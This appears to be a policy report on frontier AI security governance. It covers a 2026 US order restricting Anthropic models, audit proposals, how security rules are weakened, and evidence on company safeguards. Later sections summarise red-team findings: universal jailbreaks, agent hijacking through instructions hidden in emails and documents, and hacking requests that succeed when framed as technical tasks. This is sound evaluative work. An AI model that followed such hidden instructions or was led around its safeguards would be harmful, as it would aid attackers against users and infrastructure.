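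Critics also suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply chain risk. The evidence for this is mixed. On June 26 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, so officials were not concerned only about Anthropic. But that request came before launch, whereas Anthropic was ordered to act after launch and threatened with prosecution. Commerce also left GPT-5.5 on the market, although Anthropic found that the model could identify the same flaws. The British institute had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April after six hours of testing. However, OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak by June, and GPT-5.5 was less capable than Mythos 5.

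The shutdown also took tools away from defenders. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost it for two weeks, and partners outside the first group of exemptions waited longer. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious than losing Fable 5, because defenders had no equal substitute for it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and defenders could use them in place of Fable 5 for routine security work if, as Anthropic maintained, weaker models could do the same work.

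Ball argues that each lost week is expensive for developers because they earn back much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. He also argues that developers need large numbers of real users to learn which safeguards block too much.

The main argument for the order is that it was fast. The letter came three days after the release and took effect the same evening. A legislature could not have acted in that time, and by early December the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation into that summer's break-ins. When officials don't yet know how bad a jailbreak is, a suspension they can later lift may prevent irreversible harm, such as an attack on a power grid.

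The strength of this argument depends on the technical dispute. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 18 days of controls cost users and Anthropic $200 million, and that one serious attack would cost $10 billion. The order was then worthwhile if it made such an attack at least two percentage points less likely. That is plausible if the technique gave strangers the abilities of Mythos 5. But if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, they would switch models, and the order would have prevented almost nothing. At the same daily rate, a three-day pause for testing would have cost about $33 million, and would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an attack by only a third of a percentage point. The case for the first few days is therefore much stronger than the case for all 18.

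The order also gave the government more influence over developers. Anthropic improved its classifier and promised more cooperation, though it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and might have agreed to much of this anyway. When Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in Trump's June executive order.

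The threat makes that order's voluntary testing scheme more effective but less voluntary. Ball calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" system. Anthropic doesn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to define that power in a statute, with a fair and transparent process based on technical evidence.

### Auditing developers instead of clearing models

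Ball agrees with the administration that frontier models could cause a catastrophe, but he would regulate the companies that make them and focus less on approving each release. He wrote his proposal shortly before joining OpenAI, which would be subject to it, and he is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes a similar idea.

He would have federal law require large developers to publish safety frameworks, as state laws such as California's SB 53 already do. Private auditors would check whether each developer follows its own framework, and how it controls the use of AI to build more powerful AI inside the company. A federal agency or council would license the auditors, with perhaps one firm specialising in hacking, another in biological risks and another in the internal use of AI.

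Congress could make certification compulsory or reward developers that obtain it. The government might, for example, buy only from certified companies or protect them from some lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) had proposed protecting certified developers from liability when customers misused their models. This would encourage developers to get certified, but some victims could then sue only a criminal they may never find.

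Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay more than government agencies, buy computing power faster and develop new methods, such as continuous checks by AI. He also thinks other countries would trust them more than an arm of the US government, which could slow the spread of conflicting rules.

He gives several reasons to focus on the company, as he had also argued in a July 2025 article for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer makes many models, and some of the most important risks come from models it uses only internally. Cheaper training methods quickly make thresholds based on computing power obsolete. In future, a model's weights may change every day or differ between users, leaving officials with no fixed product to approve.

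A developer could write an undemanding framework and pass every audit. Ball accepts this criticism but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, and that developers are best placed to write a good one. After a few years, auditors who had worked inside several companies could help to write a common standard. Until then, audit quality would depend heavily on who chose and paid the auditors. If developers did both, they could avoid strict auditors, unless the government withdrew licences from lenient ones.

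In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that Ball considered very close to his proposal. The White House Accord later included outside auditors, but only as a voluntary promise.

Audits might have made the June crisis less likely, because officials would have known more about Anthropic's safeguards before the Amazon report reached them. But audits would not have shown officials on June 12 how dangerous that technique was. To learn that, someone in government still had to reproduce the jailbreak and test it on other models, as CNAS recommends. Ball's proposal would allow this by letting national security agencies continue to test models.

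## How are requirements weakened?

The June 2026 export order showed how fast a government can tighten its control over a model. Governments can loosen a security requirement just as fast, often with less publicity. Sometimes officials or legislators change the text by repealing a rule, softening it in draft, postponing it, narrowing it or overriding it with another law. In other cases the text stays the same, but the agency responsible for it loses staff, relies on inspectors paid by the companies they inspect, or stops enforcing the rule.

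### Repeal: Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, to bind companies. In Section 4.2, he directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing the largest models (Federal Register, 2023).

A company had to report who held its model's weights, what physical and digital security protected them, and how it protected its training runs against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report the results of its red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) and what it had done to improve those results. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the company had to include the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, or on whether the model could copy itself.

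The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, presumably because even a small specialised model could help design a pathogen. Neither the EU nor California has a lower threshold for such models.

The order set no minimum level of security, so a developer that guarded its weights badly could comply by reporting that it did. The repeal therefore deprived the government of information but removed no required protections. That information could still help, because officials who know that a company's weights are easy to steal can at least warn the company.

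In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed putting the reporting duty into a regulation, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The regulation was still only a proposal when Biden left office. Trump could therefore undo Biden's executive order by signing another one, whereas undoing a finished regulation would normally have required his administration to propose a repeal, take public comments and give reasons that could survive a lawsuit.

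He did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revokes 78 of Biden's orders and other actions, including this one. It criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but gives no reason specific to AI.

Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave a reason for the repeal. It calls the revoked policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and tells officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything agencies had done under the old order that hindered that innovation. It doesn't explain how the reports on tests and weights had held anyone back. The repeal revoked all of Biden's order, which also dealt with visas for AI researchers, labels for synthetic images and much else. An administration could reasonably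 object to large parts of the order without objecting to section 4.2.

### Softening in draft: the May 2026 order

On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly phoned the president that morning and told him that some in the industry worried a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Trump explained the cancellation by saying the order might cause the country to lose its lead over China.

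The executive order Trump signed on June 2 asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to their models. An outline of the earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The shorter access period is the clearest weakening of the draft. The language against compulsory licensing is a less clear change, because Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same clause from the leaked draft, although Defense One presents it as new.

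Shortening the testing window for each model from 90 days to 30 may matter less than it appears to. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, officials would be testing about six models at any time under a 90-day window, compared with two under a 30-day window, so the same team could spend about the same number of hours on each model either way.

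The government loses calendar time, which matters for experiments that run for weeks and for flaws that take a long time to repair. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast race, and that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one, but they think the benefits outweigh these problems. They warned on May 26 that without an orderly process, the White House would have to improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Less than three weeks later, Commerce sent Anthropic its letter. By then Trump had signed the softer order, but agencies had not yet written the framework it called for.

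Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement had pushed in the other direction, urging him days before the cancelled ceremony to make testing mandatory.

### Delay: the Digital Omnibus

The EU took much longer to weaken its rules and did so in public. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and Parliament adopted it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

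| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

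The main loss for security is that companies don't yet have to meet Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as poisoned data. Recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says this was delayed because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late. It adds that starting on time would have raised costs too much to be worthwhile.

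This is a fair point about Article 15 in particular, because without the standards, a company that had to comply in August 2026 would have been guessing how to do so. But lawmakers chose fixed dates, whereas under the Commission's original proposal the duties could have started earlier if the standards were ready. Now companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards bodies finish early that year.

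The delay also has a permanent effect, because the duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly. Under recital 39, one unit sold in time is enough to exempt all later units of the same type and model. A lender's credit-scoring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2035 without ever having to meet Article 15. The original Act already had this exemption, but the new date extends it to another 16 months of products. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever their age.

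A company with such a tool also has a reason to avoid changing its design, even as attackers find new ways to fool it. A routine security update would presumably not count as a significant change, but a complete redesign of the tool's defences might.

Elsewhere the Omnibus makes the law stricter. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office gains inspection powers and sole supervision of many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. It can impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

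The new ban on intimate images, which lawmakers added after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, also requires protection against misuse. It covers apps built to undress people in photographs. It also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them without major technical changes and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Recital 12 gives refusal training, content classifiers and abuse detection as examples. The provider must also respond when people find ways around the safeguards, which is in effect a binding duty to deal with jailbreaks, though only for one kind of harm. For open-weight models, the recital limits this duty to corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the model.

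The Omnibus left almost all the duties already in force unchanged, including those in Article 55 for the most capable models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, concludes that nothing already in force was rolled back, but the Omnibus did weaken one duty. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, and the Omnibus reduced this to taking measures that "support" such understanding. The change matters for security because employees who have never heard of prompt injection are easier to attack through it.

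### Narrowing: California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

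Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules didn't depend on whether a system was used in a risky setting. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. It doesn't require audits, ban dangerous releases or set a minimum level of security. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and its strictest requirements apply only to the richest companies, so it doesn't address Newsom's main objection to SB 1047.

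New York then repeated the process with the RAISE Act. The legislature passed a strict version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it unless lawmakers replaced the whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed the original bill in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions in detail.

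| | As legislators passed it | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered | Covered only if their own training passes 10^26 operations |
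| Protection for employees who report dangers | Its own section | Removed |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a disaster | 100 | More than 50 |
| Supervisor | The state's emergency services division | A new office in the financial regulator, which can write further rules |

The row on weights is the most important for security. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the theft would probably have shown an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the developer could keep the theft secret unless someone was hurt. By then, it would be too late for the state to warn hospitals or power companies that an attacker had the model without its safeguards.

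Hochul's reason was that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to her memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a reasonable complaint about the ban on unreasonable risk, since a developer would have to guess what a court might consider unreasonable, but a poor objection to a yearly audit or a $10 million fine, which were both specific. Matching California does make compliance cheaper, because a developer can write one framework for both states.

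In the negotiations, lawmakers kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and secured requirements that large developers disclose their owners and help pay for the new office. Cooley notes that the office may consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to restore a duty to report stolen weights without a new statute.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the New York governor's opening offer copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, and California had already changed that bill significantly at the request of large AI developers. A concession that companies win in one big state can therefore benefit them in another.

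### Preemption: overriding the states

Preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject, could remove both laws at once. In December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and on withholding federal broadband money from states. The order's stated reason is that 50 different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups.

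A president can't cancel a state law by order. Only Congress or a court can, and Cooley advised companies in March 2026 to keep complying with both states' laws until one of them acts. The order can still discourage new laws, although it evidently didn't deter New York. A state legislature that wants rural broadband may decide not to risk it by passing an AI bill.

The White House has also urged Congress to preempt state laws. The main bill that would do this is the Great American AI Act, the bipartisan draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that Dean Ball considered close to his own proposal for outside audits. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

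Whether preemption weakens security depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law with mandatory audits would require more than California or New York does now. If Congress only blocked the state laws, California's incident reports and whistleblower protections would disappear, and developers would be left with voluntary federal arrangements. The argument that developers would otherwise face 50 sets of rules is also weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because New York has already copied most of California's law.

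### Fewer people to apply the rules

Trump's June 2026 order gives a large part to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The same administration had spent the previous year shrinking it.

In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut CISA's 2026 budget by $491 million. It argued that the agency had spent its time on censorship, meaning its work on online misinformation, and should return to defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. The detailed budget request would have cut the agency's positions by 29%, from 3,732 to 2,649. Many employees left before Congress acted, some through buyouts. The Department of Homeland Security's plan for the autumn 2025 government shutdown listed 2,540 people at CISA. Positions include vacancies, so the number of staff fell by less than the difference between 3,732 and 2,540.

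Senator Mark Warner welcomed the June order as a "course correction" but said it could not undo "the years wasted on dismantling some of the most vital pillars" of the country's cyber defences, CIO Dive reports. The order relies on a recruitment programme called the U.S. Tech Force to bring in more security specialists, but the programme took on only 10 people between its launch in December 2025 and late May, Defense One found.

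Cuts also affected FedRAMP, the approval programme for federal cloud services. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026, for ProPublica) reports that FedRAMP was an early target of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. The programme was a "tiny outpost", in Dudley's words, so it had little capacity to spare.

This did not remove any security controls from FedRAMP's list. But reviewers still have to read the documents that cloud providers submit, and an office that loses half its reviewers must either spend half as long on each application or let a queue build up. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, is trying to avoid this choice with FedRAMP 20x, a redesign launched in March 2025 in which software checks some controls automatically and continuously. Software can confirm every hour that a database is encrypted, which a human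 assessor can't, but it is much less useful for judging whether a provider's explanation of a weakness is honest.

### Inspectors paid by the inspected

With fewer officials to check the evidence, the government relies more on the private assessors who produce it. Dudley found that companies pay the supposedly independent firms that assess them, which gives the assessors a conflict of interest.

An assessor may find that a provider's engineers share one administrator password. If the assessor reports this bluntly, the provider could lose months of federal sales and choose a more lenient firm next year. If the assessor describes the password as a minor issue that the provider is already fixing, it keeps the client. This pressure can affect the report without the assessor lying or the provider threatening anyone, because the provider can simply hire another firm.

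Having cloud providers pay their own assessors saves public money and lets FedRAMP assess more services than government staff could handle. The arrangement wasn't introduced to weaken the programme, and the conflict of interest doesn't prove that any particular report is wrong. Sceptical officials can limit the damage by rereading the reports, so combining provider-paid assessors with cuts to government staff is worse than either alone.

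The same problem could affect the outside auditors that six AI companies promised to hire under the White House Accord. Ball's proposal would at least have a government body license the auditors. A stronger safeguard would be for the government to assign an auditor to each company and collect the fee itself, so that an auditor couldn't lose a client by writing a strict report.

### Non-enforcement: the AI Diffusion Rule

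In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models. With some exceptions, a company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad. The rule took effect in January 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

On May 13, two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its export control bureau, told his officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Commerce argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. The last complaint was mainly about chips. In the announcement, Commerce gave no separate reason for giving up control of weights and proposed no narrower rule to protect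 them.

An announcement like this takes effect faster than a repeal. Commerce did not have to take public comments or issue a new regulation, and the bureau had promised not to punish companies that ignored the rule on May 15. But an announcement is less certain than a repeal, because officials can change their minds. Thirteen months later, the bureau, still under Jeffrey Kessler, claimed control over foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, which went further than the rule it had abandoned.

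Kessler's instruction was public, but an agency can achieve the same result by quietly no longer opening investigations. Outsiders may then need years to tell whether the agency stopped enforcing the law or companies were obeying it.

### Duplication and missing standards

Supporters of simplification reply that many of these changes remove paperwork without reducing protection, and this is true of some of them. The Omnibus treats a high-risk AI system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it already meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. A manufacturer of smart locks then has to prove the same thing only once, and the locks are no less secure. New York's amended law similarly lets its regulator accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict.

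A requirement is duplicative if another rule still imposes it. New York's audits were not duplicative, because no other American law required them. The EU's treatment of industrial machinery is harder to judge. The Omnibus takes AI-enabled machines out of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2, 2028. If the Commission does this well and on time, manufacturers will deal with one law instead of two and no requirements will be lost. A delay would leave machines without equivalent AI requirements until the new ones apply.

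It is also too early to tell whether missing standards were a good reason for delay. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have standards and guidance ready before the new dates. If they appear in 2027 and the duties begin that December, lawmakers will have given companies 16 more months to prepare properly. If the standards are late again, the same argument will support another postponement, and each postponement permanently exempts more products.

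### Which changes are easiest to see and to undo?

The table ranks the mechanisms from most to least visible. This ranking is a judgement based on the cases above, and the order could differ in another case.

| Mechanism | How visible is it? | How can a government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption by statute | Very: Congress debates it and votes | With another act of Congress, which may take many years |
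| Repeal of an executive order | Very: the president publishes the revocation | With a signature |
| Delay | Very, though the exemption for older products attracts less notice | The duty starts by itself, but products launched in the meantime stay exempt |
| Narrowing of a bill or law | Partly: the vote is public, but the losses are in the definitions | With a new bill, or partly through a regulator's rules |
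| Non-enforcement | Partly if officials announce it, hardly at all if they don't | With an instruction to staff |
| Softening in draft | Hardly, unless somebody leaks the draft | By amending the order, or with a new bill if the draft became a statute |
| Assessors' conflict of interest | Hardly: the payment rules are public, but a lenient report looks like any other | By changing who chooses and pays the assessor |
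| Cuts to staff and budget | Hardly: the totals are public, but not the checks that nobody carried out | By hiring and training, which takes years |

Executive orders that impose or remove security requirements are easy to reverse, which makes them a poor basis for security measures that take years to build. A developer deciding whether to spend heavily on a more secure data centre will give little weight to a duty that the next president can easily cancel. Statutes offer more certainty because they are harder to repeal, but a badly written preemption law would be hard to repeal too.

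Staff cuts deserve more attention than they get, because they are hard to see and slow to undo. A new president could restore the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 on the first day in office, but the reports would be of little use until the government had hired people who could tell whether companies were describing their security accurately.

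## Do companies secure their models when no rule makes them?

Removing a security rule does little harm if developers would protect their models anyway. Some do a lot that no law requires, but the effort varies greatly between companies. Outsiders can see much less of what companies do against model theft than of what they do against jailbreaks.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release by attacking them, to protect unreleased weights, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled these promises.

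In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three concern model weights: whether the company has cybersecurity practices to protect them, whether it runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept that part of the commitments. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

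The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Test for all the risks on the White House's list | 2 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect disloyal insiders | 1 |

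Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero on all three questions about weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. With eleven companies at zero and none above 67%, the average can't exceed 21%, so 17% must be right.

A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company's security is bad. A company may guard its weights well without disclosing how, partly because a detailed description would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures, so the others could probably say more. Some zeros also reflect a company's business. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, and several other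 signatories mostly use other developers' models.

The scoring can be too generous as well. A company could earn a point with a document even if it also acted against the promise. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before 2023. The White House did not set up a system to monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of any future pledge should publish a report within, say, six months on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House Accord of September 2026 includes dates, but the commitments announced so far do not include such a report.

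Chinese developers disclose even less. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results out by launch day. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that the companies may have tested privately. They must have done so for many public chatbots, because China requires a security assessment before launch, but that assessment goes to the regulator.

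### How long a safeguard holds

Attacking a model gives better evidence about its safeguards than reading what its developer has published. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the answers it extracted with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

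The best safeguards take much longer to beat than they used to. The institute compared two unnamed leading models released six months apart. Its experts broke the earlier one in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new kind of attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

Two models are too few to show a trend, and both tests covered only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The comparison shows what a developer can achieve if it tries. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent models in the same report. Even a well-defended model was often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, partly because some classifiers detect only one kind of request. Biology is also easier to defend than hacking, because fewer people have an innocent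 reason to ask the dangerous questions.

The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into them. The institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how often attacks on them succeeded in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097).

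Attackers have improved too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the July launch. It reportedly found some within hours, though with extensive inside access. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks that the nonprofit tester FAR.AI reported later in July. Whether a safeguard works therefore depends heavily on who attacks it and what access they have.

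### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI has compared Chinese and American models several times. In its September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against a model that can act on its user's behalf. NIST (2025) reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on American models.

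CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is more favourable to a Chinese developer. To test hijacking, CAISI hid malicious instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents that the model worked with in a simulated office. It also measured how readily the model helped with hacking and biology.

| What CAISI tested | How GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Hijacking, with the best of 31 publicly known attacks | Never hijacked |
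| Hijacking, with attacks that software tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones |
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 tasks that involved writing exploits, without openly malicious wording | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |

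GLM-5.2 usually refused hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it did the same kind of work when the request was framed as a technical task. Criminals don't need to state their motive, so this safeguard would mainly stop careless ones. Kimi K3, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, behaved similarly. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network.

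The comparison with American models is slightly unfair to Z.ai. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their developers' safeguards on, including classifiers where the developer used them. This is the right way to test what someone who downloads the weights gets, but it shows less about how carefully Z.ai protects its own service. Z.ai has since released a successor, GLM-5.3.

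Private testers have found weak safeguards in Chinese models too. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) used attacks that need little skill to get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts, on subjects including weapons, hacking and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed a publicly known weakness.

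But nationality explains only part of this, because the two models that FAR.AI's testers defeated cheaply, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, are both American.

### Grading the companies

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff collected the evidence, up to June 3, from public documents, test results and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts assigned grades, which the institute averaged. A score of 4.3 would be an A+.

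| Company | Country | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade in summer 2026 | Score in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | D | F | 0.65 |
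| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Besides security, these grades reflect military work, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling future AI, so a company could secure its weights perfectly and still get a D. The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places, which may mean that careful companies are more willing to answer or that answering raised their grades. Still, the ranking broadly agrees with the attack tests, in which Anthropic and OpenAI did well and xAI and DeepSeek did badly.

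Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU and signed the whole Code of Practice, which suggests that signing up to strict rules is not enough. Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth. However, the Commission could not yet enforce the duties when the institute collected its evidence, so the index compares companies under rules without penalties.

The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger they had defined in advance. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Kunreuther and Heal's model of interdependent security would predict this, since a firm gains little from being careful alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have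 a durable replacement.

### Do safeguards survive in open-weight models?

Users can remove trained refusals from an open-weight model, but the testers in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) had little need to, because DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks barely slowed them down.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in open-weight models that work with proteins, filtering could remove a harmful ability without doing much damage to useful ones. But the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on new data. Filtering would therefore stop a casual user more reliably than a laboratory with its own data and some computing power.

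Weak safeguards matter less if open-weight models are far behind closed ones, but the gap is narrowing. The institute measured a lag in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. For the later figure, it gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a long simulated attack on a company network, then looked for the closed model with similar results. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on the long attack.

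CAISI measured a longer lag, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's report had presented the model as competitive with leading American ones, but CAISI found it did worse on some tests the company had not reported. These weaker results would not have come to light under a rule that relied on developers' own choice of tests.

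Open-weight models are catching up quickly. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on a company, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected companies rather than to banks.

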